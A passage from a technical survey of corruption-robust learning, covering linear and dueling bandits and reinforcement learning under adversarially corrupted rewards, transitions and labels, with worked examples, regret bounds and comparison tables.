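Bogunovic and colleagues also proved that for every d there is a problem with d actions in which any algorithm, even one that knows C, has regret Ω(dC) with probability at least one half. This extends the Ω(C) bound for two arms.

A simple example gives the same result. Each of d actions has its own feature, so learning about one gives no information about the others. One action, chosen at random, pays 1 and the rest pay 0. A strong adversary changes the reward to 0 the first C times the learner takes the good action. Until the adversary has made all C changes, the learner sees only zeros and cannot tell which action is good.

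With ten actions and C = 100, at most five actions can receive 100 pulls each in the first 500 rounds. With probability at least one half, the good action is not among them, so the learner has pulled it fewer than 100 times and lost more than 400. In general, with d actions, the learner loses at least dC/2 − C in this case.

This example is an ordinary bandit with K = d arms, so the factor K is also unavoidable in ordinary bandits against a strong adversary. The Tsallis-INF bound lacks this factor only because it measures the corruption of a weak adversary, which would have to lower the good arm's reward in every round.

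### What a strong adversary gains from rare actions

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, measured this difference between adversaries precisely. Let εₜ(a) be the corruption that the adversary plans for action a in round t, and let aₜ be the action the learner takes. In symbols, the two measures of total corruption introduced earlier are

- C = Σ |εₜ(aₜ)| for a strong adversary, and
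- C∞ = Σ maxₐ |εₜ(a)| for a weak one.

C is never larger than C∞. Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is of order d√T + dC against a strong adversary and d√T + √d·C∞ against a weak one, up to logarithms. With 100 features and a budget of 1,000, the corruption terms are 100,000 and 10,000. (These are worst cases over all sets of actions. With d separate arms, Tsallis-INF does better than √d·C∞.)

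The difference arises from how a learner estimates the reward of an action it seldom takes. Suppose it draws one of 25 separate arms at random in each of m rounds. It sees arm 1 in about one round out of 25, so it estimates that arm's reward by adding up the rewards from those rounds, multiplying by 25 and dividing by m. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws arm 1, so each unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 25/m. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so it affects arm 1's estimate only one time in 25, and the average shift per unit is 1/m.

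When actions share features, a weak adversary can do more damage, because a false reward for one action also affects the estimates for others. It can plan to raise some rewards and lower others so that the same estimate shifts in the same direction whichever action is drawn. With a well-chosen mixture of actions, the average shift per unit of corruption is still at most √d/m, compared with d/m for a strong adversary.

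The algorithm of Liu and colleagues draws actions from such a mixture, discards those whose estimates are too low, and repeats with twice as many rounds. The margin for discarding an action includes an allowance of order dC/m or √d·C∞/m, so the algorithm needs one of the two budgets, C or C∞, as an input.

Drawing actions at random is essential here. If a learner's choices are predictable, a weak adversary can predict the next action and corrupt that one alone, which makes C∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm therefore has a worst-case regret of Ω(d√T + dC∞). This includes CW-OFUL, which always takes the action with the highest upper bound. They leave open whether √d·C∞ is achievable when the available actions change from round to round.

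### When the linear model is slightly wrong

Rewards are rarely an exact linear function of the features, and a learner can treat the deviations as corruption. If every reward deviates by up to 0.01, the total corruption C can reach 0.01T over T rounds, which makes the regret bound linear in T.

Liu and colleagues show that the result is much better if the model is accurate for good actions and wrong mainly for bad ones. Suppose the deviation for each action is at most ρ times the amount by which that action falls short of the best. The corruption C counts only the actions taken, so it is at most ρ times the regret. Let R be the regret. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound d√T + dC becomes

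R ≤ d√T + dρR.

If ρ is at most 1/(2d), R is at most 2d√T, so the deviations only double the bound. A specialized algorithm tolerates larger deviations, up to order 1/√d, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

### When the clean rewards are adversarial too

In an *adversarial* linear bandit, an adversary chooses the coefficients θ and can change them every round. Regret compares the learner with the best single action over all rounds. A second adversary may corrupt the observed rewards. We can't treat this corruption as another change in θ, because it doesn't have to be linear in the features and may depend on which action the learner drew.

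Algorithms for this problem usually divide an observed reward by the probability of the action taken, as Tsallis-INF does with losses. If the learner takes an action 1% of the time, a strong adversary can wait for one of those rounds and use one unit of corruption to shift the action's total estimated reward by 100. Against a weak adversary, Liu and colleagues match the bound for fixed coefficients, Õ(d√T + √d·C∞). Against a strong one, they obtain Õ(√(d³T) + dC) and leave open whether the first term can be reduced to d√T. With 100 features and a million rounds, d√T is 100,000, but √(d³T) is a million, as large as the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

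Di and Gu answered this question in October 2026 with an algorithm called CRW-FTRL. It gives each action a radius, a number that controls how strongly a reward can change the estimates. Because the radius replaces the division by a small probability, a strong adversary gains nothing extra by waiting for a rare action. The radii never decrease, and the algorithm chooses them together with its action probabilities. It offsets the remaining error in the estimates by adjusting the rule that sets those probabilities.

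For K actions, the regret is Õ(√(dT log K) + dC). For infinitely many actions, Di and Gu apply the algorithm to a fine grid of actions and obtain Õ(d√T + dC). This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so making the clean rewards adversarial doesn't change the best achievable rate.

The method still requires knowing C, and the number of actions in the grid grows exponentially with d, so it is impractical for general action sets. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate. Liu and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for a strong adversary, but its bound is much larger, at Õ(d³√T + d^(5/2)·C).

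### Choosing a tolerance in advance

CW-OFUL uses C to set its threshold α. If C is unknown, He and colleagues replace it with a tolerance C̄ that the designer chooses in advance. The regret is Õ(d√T + dC̄) as long as the actual corruption is at most C̄, but the theorem gives no guarantee if the corruption is larger.

A natural choice is C̄ = √T, because it keeps the second term no larger than the first. With ten features and a million rounds, the algorithm then tolerates a corruption of 1,000 with a regret bound of about 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising the tolerance to 10,000 increases the bound to 110,000, even if there is no corruption.

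He et al. prove that every algorithm faces this trade-off against a strong adversary. If an algorithm's regret without corruption is at most R, then on some problem instance, corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret linear in T. The proof generalizes a result of Bogunovic et al. for two features. Like the earlier lower bound for learners with logarithmic regret, it relies on the fact that a learner with low regret rarely tries actions that look poor.

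Suppose there are 11 separate arms, a million rounds and R = 10,000. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and the others give 1/8, so each pull of another arm loses 1/8. The learner can make at most 80,000 such pulls on average, so at least one of the ten other arms is pulled no more than 8,000 times on average. With probability at least one half, that arm is pulled fewer than 16,000 times.

Suppose instead that this arm's true reward is 3/8, but an adversary lowers it to 1/8 whenever the learner pulls the arm. Doing this for 16,000 pulls takes a total corruption of 4,000. With probability at least one half, the learner never observes the arm's true reward and loses at least 1/8 in each of the remaining 984,000 rounds, or at least 123,000 in total. A learner that checked poor-looking arms more often could exhaust the adversary's budget, but its regret without corruption would be higher.

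A weak adversary would have to lower this arm's reward in every one of the million rounds, for a total corruption of 250,000. The proof therefore doesn't apply to weak adversaries, and a learner can adapt to them without choosing a tolerance. *Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) achieves Õ(d√T + d^(3/2)·C∞) with unknown C∞ if the actions available in each round come from a fixed distribution. He and colleagues note that combining CW-OFUL with COBE, an existing method for handling unknown corruption, gives Õ(d√T + dC∞) without this assumption.

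Bogunovic and colleagues showed that a learner can also adapt to a strong adversary if the available actions vary enough from round to round. With that much variation, a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, still gathers data on every feature. Its regret is of order √(dT) + C, ignoring logarithms and treating the amount of variation as a constant, and it doesn't need to know C. The example with 11 arms doesn't contradict this, because its actions never change. For a fixed set of actions and unknown C, their algorithm's regret bound has an added C² term, which makes the bound useless once C reaches √T.

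### Extreme noise and nonlinear rewards

The results so far assume that very large random errors are rare. In finance, for example, they are more common. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, assume only that the average of |noise|^q is bounded for some q between 1 and 2. When q is below 2, the noise may have infinite variance. Their regret bound is

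Õ(dT^(1/q) + dT^((2−q)/(2q))·C)

when C is at least 1. With q = 2, this is the familiar d√T + dC. With q = 1.4 and a million rounds, the first term is about 19 times as large as with q = 2, and so is the cost of each unit of corruption.

The algorithm uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small prediction errors and linear for large ones, so an extreme reward has a limited effect. It also divides each error by a scale that is larger for uncertain observations. When corruption determines this scale, an observation's weight is proportional to √d/(C·u(x)), as in CW-OFUL. The computation per round doesn't grow over time, whereas an earlier method for corrupted rewards with extreme noise refits its estimate to all past data every round.

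Tani and Futami ran both methods for 5,000 rounds with ten features and an adversary that reversed the sign of the average reward until it had used up a budget of 100. When the noise had finite variance, the two methods had similar regret, but the new one was several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite variance, the older method's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption, while the new method's grew more slowly with or without corruption. The new method's guarantee for unknown C requires an upper bound C̄ and contains C̄ in place of C, so a designer still has to choose a tolerance, although the paper describes the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of C.

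Researchers have also extended uncertainty weighting to rewards that aren't linear in any known features, as Di and Gu note. Another approach to such rewards relies on ordinary regression programs, and its bound depends on corruption in a different way. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, assume that the true reward function belongs to a known finite class 𝓕, and that the contexts, such as visitors' characteristics, come from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm calls the regression program only about log T times. If an adversary corrupts at most C rounds, the regret is

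Õ(√(TD(C + log(|𝓕|/δ)))),

where δ is the probability of failure and D measures how hard the actions are to explore (for separate actions, it is their number). Here C multiplies T under the square root instead of adding to the regret. With D = 10, a million rounds and 100 corrupted rounds, the corruption contributes about 32,000, compared with a term of dC = 1,000 for a linear problem with ten features. The regret still grows more slowly than T as long as C does.

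### Logarithmic regret in linear problems

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* examines how far the guarantees of Tsallis-INF, including its √C corruption term, extend to linear problems. It measures regret on observed rewards and assumes that the corruption is linear in the features.

A linear learner can sometimes find the best action with very little regret, because one poor but informative action may reveal the coefficients that matter. The paper's algorithm exploits this when rewards are uncorrupted. Its regret is then proportional to log T, with a factor that reflects the regret incurred in gathering this information and can be far smaller than 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best actions.

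Corruption removes part of this advantage. The paper constructs problems in which information is easy to obtain but every algorithm still has a worst-case regret of at least order √(C/Δ), or √T if that is smaller. With Δ = 0.01 and C = 100, √(C/Δ) is 100, while √C is 10. The algorithm's corruption term grows as √C/Δ^(129/256), which nearly matches this lower bound.

With infinitely many actions, regret also depends on the shape of the action set. The paper proves a corruption term of order √C, up to a logarithmic factor, if each action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. This condition holds when the best action is at the corner of a polygon but fails when it is on the edge of a disk, where an action at a small distance r from the best one loses only about r²/2, so a small corruption can hide the difference. For one set of actions with two features that fails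 the condition, the paper proves that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order C^(2/3) when C is about √T. Over a million rounds, C is then about 1,000 and the lower bound is of order 100, about three times √C.

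## Tasks with many steps: corrupted rewards and transitions

In a bandit, a false reward distorts the learner's estimate of one action, or of similar actions if they share features. In a Markov decision process, it also distorts the estimates for every earlier decision that could lead to that reward. An adversary may also alter only the transitions, which determine where the learner's actions take it.

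### How a false reward spreads backwards

Suppose a task restarts after every H steps. One such run is an episode. Let Q_h(s, a) be the reward a learner can expect from step h onwards if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and let V_h(s) be the highest of these values in state s. Then

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V_{h+1}(s′) over possible next states s′.

Nothing remains to be earned after step H, so a learner can start with the last step and work backwards.

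For example, a warehouse robot takes three steps per episode (H = 3) and earns a reward only at the third. At the entrance it chooses the north or the south corridor. The north corridor leads to the north dock, and the south corridor leads to either the south dock or a shelf. An adversary falsifies the rewards at the south dock, which raises the robot's estimate of the reward there from 0.4 to 0.9.

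| Step | Place | Correct value | Estimate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | North dock | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | South dock | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | South shelf | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | North corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | South corridor | 0.5 (go to the shelf) | 0.9 (go to the dock) |
| 1 | Entrance | 0.6 (go north) | 0.9 (go south) |

The false rewards at step 3 change the robot's choices at steps 1 and 2, and it earns 0.4 instead of 0.6.

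Suppose instead that all the rewards are true, but someone diverts the robot to an empty storeroom on half of its trips through the north corridor. The estimate for that corridor falls to 0.3, so the robot goes to the south shelf and earns 0.5.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, measure corrupted rewards and corrupted transitions on one scale. The amount of corruption is the most the adversary can shift the sum of the immediate reward and the next state's value, when state values can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Apart from scaling, sending the robot to the wrong place with certainty counts as 1, the same as changing a reward from 0 to 1.

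Corrupted transitions are much harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If only the rewards are corrupted, a learner can achieve regret of order √T over T episodes, measured on the observed rewards, even when an adversary chooses every reward. Wei and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible once the adversary also chooses all the transitions. The bounds below therefore depend on the amount of corruption.

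### Supervising fast learners over many steps

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, adapted the multi-layer race for bandits to this problem. Here C is the number of corrupted episodes, which the learner doesn't know. The adversary is weak and may choose all the rewards and transitions in those episodes.

The bandit method picks at random among the actions it has not yet eliminated, which fails in long tasks. With two remaining actions at each of 20 steps, it would follow any given sequence of actions in only about one episode in a million. The new method therefore runs about log T copies of an optimistic learner, which picks the action with the highest upper bound, as UCB does. The slower copies, which learn from fewer episodes, again correct the faster ones.

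One difficulty is that a slow copy may follow a different route through the task and never reach the states where a fast copy is making mistakes. The fastest copy therefore starts each episode, and at every step a slower copy takes over with small probability. The slower copy then learns how much reward it could have earned from the states that the faster one visits.

The other difficulty is that an optimistic learner never rules out an action. Each copy therefore also computes lower bounds, and it passes an action to the next faster copy only if the action's upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. To tighten these bounds, each copy computes them twice, once from its own episodes and once from all episodes. When using all episodes, copy ℓ adds an allowance for corruption of order 2^ℓ/n after n visits.

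With S states and A actions, the regret is

Õ(C√(SAT) + S²AC + SAC²),

ignoring factors that depend on H and assuming C is at least 1. Regret here compares the learner with the best policy for each episode's actual rewards and transitions, corrupted or not. The proof first bounds the regret on the clean task and then adds at most H for each corrupted episode. A loss of order CH is unavoidable under this definition, because the adversary can give a reward only to the action that the learner is least likely to take.

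This bound is weak because C multiplies √T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) reduces the dependence on C and T to √T + C², but its algorithm is computationally inefficient. With a million episodes and C = 100, the first bound is about 110,000 and the second about 11,000, ignoring factors other than C and T. With C = 1,000, both are at least a million, so neither guarantees anything.

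### Testing several guesses of C

Wei and colleagues achieved Õ(√T + C) without knowing C, which gives 1,100 and 2,000 in these two cases. Their method, COBE from the previous section, takes any algorithm that needs to know C and runs several copies of it, each with a different guess of C.

With a million episodes, the guesses are roughly 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. Smaller guesses are unnecessary because the regret bound already contains √T = 1,000. The method uses the first copy in about half of the episodes, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth. As in the multi-layer race, each copy receives only its share of a weak adversary's corruption. If the total is 4,000 units, about 500 reach the third copy. Each copy can therefore be set to tolerate roughly 500 units instead of its full guess.

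The method then compares the rewards that the copies earn. If the true C is 3,000, the first two guesses are too low, but this matters only if it causes losses. When a copy with a lower guess earns clearly less than one with a higher guess, after allowing for chance and each copy's expected regret, the method drops the lowest guess and restarts with the others. Otherwise, it keeps them all. The learner therefore never has to estimate C itself.

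This bound's dependence on C and T matches that of a lower bound by Wu and colleagues, which Wei and colleagues cite. The corruption term contains a factor of SA, so with ten states and four actions, each unit of corruption may add 40 units of regret. If one policy is better than all others by at least Δ, a refined version of the bound replaces √T with 1/Δ whenever 1/Δ is smaller. This version assumes that every episode starts in the same state.

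### Tasks with too many states to list

A robot with a camera will rarely see the same image twice, so it has to generalize from one state to another. When values are linear in d features, Wei and colleagues found an efficient method whose corruption term can be as large as √(CT), or 10,000 for C = 100 and a million episodes. They also proved a corruption term of order C, but only for an inefficient algorithm with a factor of d⁴.

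Ye and colleagues removed most of this penalty by extending uncertainty weighting, described in the previous section, to nonlinear functions and many steps. They measure the uncertainty of a new observation by how far any value function that remains plausible could differ from the current estimate on that observation, relative to its differences on past data. Observations with high uncertainty again count for less. Working backwards from the last step, the learner fits a function at each step to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The weights limit how much the false rewards at the south dock could change the estimate there, and so how much error reaches the corridor and the entrance.

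For linear functions, the sum of the weighted uncertainties is easy to bound, because a linear function divided by a constant is still linear. Many nonlinear classes lack this property. The proof instead groups observations with similar uncertainties, whose weights are then nearly equal and almost cancel out. The resulting regret is

Õ(√(TH·D·log N) + D·C).

Here N measures how many functions the learner has to distinguish, and D is the *eluder dimension* summed over all steps. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of observations in which none can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones. It is about d for linear functions and grows as d² for quadratic ones.

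In the linear case, the bound becomes √(TH²d³) + HdC. If the total reward in each episode is at most 1, then with d = 10 features, H = 5 steps, T = 1,000,000 episodes and C = 100, the first term is about 158,000 and the corruption term is 5,000.

The method withstands a strong adversary, but it requires the corruption level C, or an upper limit on it, as input. If the true corruption exceeds this limit, the regret can grow in proportion to T. Against a weak adversary, COBE removes this requirement and keeps the same bound.

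### When a fixed fraction of episodes is corrupt

If an adversary corrupts 1% of all episodes, the bound of Ye and colleagues allows a loss per episode of order HdC/T, even in the long run. With ten features (d = 10), five steps (H = 5) and C/T = 0.01, HdC/T is 0.5, while the largest possible loss per episode is 1.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee that doesn't grow directly with d. An adversary may replace any reward and next state in a fraction ε of the episodes, and the learner doesn't need to know ε. The guarantee applies to the final policy and does not limit regret during training.

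The starting point is natural policy gradient, which repeatedly collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, fits a linear function to the long-term rewards of different actions, and makes the better actions more likely. This method is already robust if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Corrupting a small share ε of a large batch then raises the average squared error of the fit by at most order ε. The error itself is therefore of order √ε, and so is the final policy's shortfall compared with the best policy.

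A single arbitrarily large false reward can ruin an ordinary regression. The *filtered policy gradient* finds observations that pull the fit unusually hard in one direction, removes some of the most extreme and refits, repeating until the remaining observations agree well enough. This gives a shortfall of order ε^(1/4). With ε = 1%, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, compared with 0.1 for √ε, before multiplying by task-dependent factors.

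No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below ε/(2(1 − γ)), where the discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1%, this lower bound is 0.05, far below the upper bound.

The guarantee also requires that training episodes can start from varied situations, including those a good policy would meet. Zhang and colleagues analyzed a version that explores by itself, but it requires ε as an input and its error is of order d²ε^(1/7). With d = 10 features and ε = 1%, that is about 52, so the bound is useless.

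They tested the filtered method with neural networks on six simulated robot tasks. The attacker reversed the sign of the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard policy-gradient method failed completely, while the filtered one did about as well as the standard method without an attack. With a factor of 100, the standard method taught a two-legged "cheetah" to run backwards. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, the standard method still learned normally when the factor was 4 or less, as the theory for bounded rewards suggests. Larger false rewards harmed the standard method more but were easier for the filter to detect. The attacker adjusted only the size of the false rewards, so a subtler attack might do better against the filter.

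### Robust averages in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a single false reward of 1,000 shifts the entry by 100. The error then spreads to earlier states whenever the maximum picks that entry.

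*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* replaces the reward r with a robust average of all the rewards observed so far for that state and action. The algorithm uses half of these rewards to choose an upper and a lower cutoff, then averages the rewards in the other half that lie between the cutoffs. This trimmed mean can still occasionally fail, so the algorithm replaces it with zero if it falls outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. The algorithm also uses zero during an initial period, when it has too little data.

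In this model, each reward has a probability ε of being replaced by a value that the adversary chooses, while transitions remain honest. After T steps, the largest error in the table is

Õ(1/√T) + O(σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ))),

where σ bounds the means and standard deviations of the clean rewards, and λ is the share of steps spent on the least visited pair of state and action. The first term shrinks with more data and has the usual rate for Q-learning without corruption. The second does not shrink.

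The paper's lower bound on the error is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ now bounds only the standard deviation. It arises because, as explained earlier, rare large rewards are hard to tell from false ones. Both bounds depend on ε and γ in the same way, but only the upper bound depends on λ. With 100 equally visited pairs, the upper bound is 100 times as large as the lower one, ignoring constants. If each pair's clean reward never varies, the error that more data can't remove disappears. The median of the rewards observed for a pair is then the correct value, as long as most of them are clean.

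The algorithm requires ε or an upper bound on it as input. It can work without bounds on the clean rewards' mean and variance if the plausible range grows slowly over time. When the data come from a single run, consecutive states resemble each other, so the algorithm uses only every τ-th step, which multiplies the first error term by about √τ. In simulations of small tasks such as a grid world and a taxi problem, ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the robust versions came close to the correct values.

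Temporal-difference learning evaluates a fixed policy with the same kind of update, but without taking a maximum over actions. When the policy being evaluated also collects the data, this is equivalent to Q-learning with one available action per state, so the upper bound also covers temporal-difference learning with a table of values. The unavoidable error remains because it comes from estimating an average reward, which is necessary even when there is no choice of action.

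### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the learner receives N records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and can't collect any more. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an adversary inspects all the records and replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. It can concentrate its changes where data are scarce, unlike in the Q-learning model, where the false rewards occur at random.

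Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records for each of 100 state-action pairs. With ε = 0.2%, the adversary can change 200 of the 100,000 records. If it picks them all from one pair, it controls 20% of that pair's records. Suppose the recorded rewards average 0.6 for this pair and 0.5 for an uncorrupted alternative. The pair's true average could be 0.6, or it could be 0.4 with 200 rewards changed from 0 to 1. The learner can't distinguish these two cases, so whichever option it chooses, it loses 0.1 in one of them.

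With ten times as many records, the loss would still be half of 100 × ε, because the adversary could then change 2,000 of the pair's 10,000. If the same mistake affects every step of a task, the loss grows in proportion to H. Zhang and colleagues prove a general lower bound of Ω(dHε) for values that are linear in d features, where a table with S states and A actions has d = SA. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner can choose in advance how often each pair appears in the dataset.

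Their algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration, divides the records into H groups, one for each step, and works backwards from the last step. At each step, it adds the estimated value of the next state to each observed reward and uses robust regression to predict this sum from the features. It may then subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The policy chooses the action with the highest result. Using separate groups keeps the errors in the next step's values independent of the current step's data.

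The guarantee depends on coverage. If the data cover every direction in feature space, no penalty is necessary. Let ξ measure how well they cover the least represented direction (for a table, this is the share of records for the rarest pair). Ignoring factors other than N, ξ and ε, the final policy's shortfall is at most of order

1/(ξ√N) + ε/ξ.

The second term is the floor that remains with unlimited data. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the best possible coverage gives a floor of order dε, which matches the lower bound up to powers of H. In the example, ξ is 1% and ε/ξ is 0.2. The algorithm doesn't require ξ or ε as input, provided the robust regression doesn't require ε.

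Most datasets leave out many situations, so the algorithm needs the penalty to avoid actions that look good on little data. It can still compete with any policy whose situations the data cover. Let κ be the largest factor by which that policy visits a situation-action pair more often than the dataset does. The corruption term is now of order √(κε), so for fixed κ it shrinks only with the square root of ε. At ε = 0.2%, √ε is about 22 times ε. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a tighter penalty could improve this rate. In the tabular case, an existing penalty proportional to ε divided by a pair's share of the data is smaller for well-covered pairs. In their simulation with linear features, however, that penalty grew rapidly as coverage became poor.

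With partial coverage, the learner must also know ε or a tight upper bound on it. Suppose 1% of the records are for arm 1 and show an average reward of 1, while the rest are for arm 2 and show an average of 0.5. If the data are clean, arm 1 is better. But if ε is 1%, the adversary could have changed every record for arm 1, whose true reward may be 0. A learner that finds the best arm on clean data must choose arm 1, so if arm 1's true reward is 0, it gets 0.5 less reward than arm 2 would give. A learner that knows ε is 1% can ignore arm 1 and choose arm 2. An online learner could try both arms equally often, and an adversary controlling 1% of the rounds could then shift either average by only about 0.02.

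The next table compares these results. The first three rows give regret over T episodes, the fourth and the last two give the final policy's shortfall, and the Q-learning row gives the error in the value table. All bounds show only the dependence on C, ε and the amount of data, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Setting and source | Adversary | Must the learner know C or ε? | Bound | Lower bound |
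|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, layered learners (Lykouris and colleagues) | Weak, corrupts rewards and transitions in C episodes | No | C√T + C² | √T + C |
| Online, several guesses of C (Wei and colleagues) | Weak, corrupts rewards and transitions | No | √T + C | √T + C |
| Online, uncertainty weighting (Ye and colleagues) | Strong, corrupts rewards and transitions | Yes, or an upper limit | √T + C | √T + C |
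| Policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | Strong, corrupts rewards and transitions in a fraction ε of episodes | No | √ε for bounded false rewards, ε^(1/4) otherwise | ε |
| Q-learning (*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*) | Replaces each reward with probability ε | Yes, or an upper limit | 1/√T + √ε | √ε |
| Offline, full coverage (Zhang and colleagues) | Inspects the dataset and replaces a fraction ε of records | No | 1/√N + ε | ε |
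| Offline, partial coverage (Zhang and colleagues) | Inspects the dataset and replaces a fraction ε of records | Yes, or a tight upper limit | 1/√N + √ε | ε |

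## Learning online from comparisons when some labels are flipped

In each round, a *dueling bandit* shows a user two options, such as two answers to a question, and receives one label recording which the user preferred, rather than a reward. The user prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the clean reward and the link function σ is increasing, such as the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model.

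The learner should still show good options, so regret measures how far the clean rewards of both options fall below that of the best one. Comparing the best option with itself adds no regret, but it teaches the learner nothing because the label is then a coin toss.

An adversary may flip up to C labels over T rounds. Di and colleagues consider a strong adversary, which sees both options and the true label before deciding whether to flip.

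### Why flips do more damage in lopsided comparisons

Every flip turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, so it counts as a corruption of size 1. But its effect on the estimated rewards depends on how close the comparison is.

Suppose 100 users compare the same two options. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of them prefer the first, the estimated difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)). When the votes split 50 to 50, one flip moves this estimate from 0 to −0.04. When they split 98 to 2, one flip moves it ten times as far, from 3.89 to 3.48. Random variation in the votes has the same effect. A nearly unanimous vote therefore shows which option is better but gives very little information about how much better it is.

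The constant κ measures this problem as the smallest slope of σ over all possible reward differences. If rewards lie between −B and B, differences can reach 2B, and the Bradley-Terry model gives κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

| B | Highest possible chance of winning | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 57 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 405 |

### A short list of options

The earliest results concern K fixed options, one of which beats each of the others more than half the time. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which its chance of beating option i exceeds one half, and let Δ be the smallest of these gaps. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, proved a regret bound that Di and colleagues summarize as

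Õ(K²C/Δ + Σ K²/Δᵢ²).

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) improved this bound to Õ(C + Σ 1/Δᵢ + √K). With C = 100 and ten options, nine of which lose to the best one 60% of the time, the earlier bound is about 190,000 and the new one is about 190, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Neither algorithm needs to know C, but both results assume a weak adversary, which corrupts the outcomes of all possible pairs before the learner picks one. Someone who flips labels after seeing the two answers is more powerful. The algorithms also learn about each option separately, so they are unsuitable for choosing among thousands of possible answers.

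### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

Di and colleagues' algorithm, RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandits), describes options by d features and assumes that rewards are linear in them, with unknown coefficients θ. Let φᵢ be the difference between the features of the two options in round i, and let oᵢ be the observed label, which is 1 if the first option won. The learner estimates θ by solving

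λθ + Σ wᵢ(σ(φᵢᵀθ) − oᵢ)φᵢ = 0,

where the sum covers all past rounds. The term σ(φᵢᵀθ) is the predicted chance that the first option wins, so the bracket contains the prediction error. If every weight wᵢ is 1 and λ is 0, the solution for the Bradley-Terry model is the θ that makes the observed labels most likely. A small positive λ keeps the estimate stable when there is little data.

A flip changes oᵢ by 1 and so changes the sum by wᵢφᵢ. To limit this effect, RCDB borrows the weights of CW-OFUL, the linear bandit algorithm described earlier:

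wᵢ = min{1, α/uᵢ}, with uᵢ = √(φᵢᵀV⁻¹φᵢ).

The matrix V starts as λ times the identity matrix and grows by κwᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ in each round. The weight wᵢ depends only on the pair shown, so a surprising label counts as much as an expected one.

As with CW-OFUL, the C flips together can shift the estimate by at most αC, relative to the learner's uncertainty. Setting α = √d/(C√κ) makes this bound √(d/κ). Random variation in honest labels causes an error of the same order, so the total error β is also of order √(d/κ).

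RCDB then shows the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus β times the uncertainty about their difference. This rule favors two options that both look good and that the learner can't yet rank reliably. The regret in each round is at most 2βu, where u is the uncertainty about the pair it shows. Ignoring logarithms, the uncertainties add up to about √(dT/κ) in rounds with full weight and √d·C/√κ in the others. Multiplying by β gives a regret of

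Õ(d√T/κ + dC/κ).

The learner must again know C or choose a tolerance in advance, and it has no useful guarantee if the number of flips exceeds this tolerance.

### A matching lower bound

Di and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of Ω((d√T + dC)/κ) for some link function, even if it knows C. To see where the dC term comes from, suppose there are ten options, each with its own feature. One has a reward of 1/4 and wins 75% of its comparisons with the others, which all have a reward of 0. If the adversary flips a third of those wins, the best option wins only 50% of the time and looks the same as the other nine.

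With C = 100, the adversary can disguise at least 100 comparisons that involve the good option. If the good option is chosen at random from the ten, the learner has at least a one-half chance of showing it in fewer than 100 of the first 250 rounds, by the same counting argument as for linear bandits. In that case, the learner shows two inferior options in more than 150 rounds and loses 1/2 in each, for a total of more than 75. Because the labels are already noisy, the adversary needs only about one flip for every four comparisons it disguises.

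The factor 1/κ comes from a change of scale. If all rewards are multiplied by 1/κ and the link function is flattened to compensate, every label keeps the same probability, but each mistake loses 1/κ times as much reward.

### Using the slope where comparisons are close

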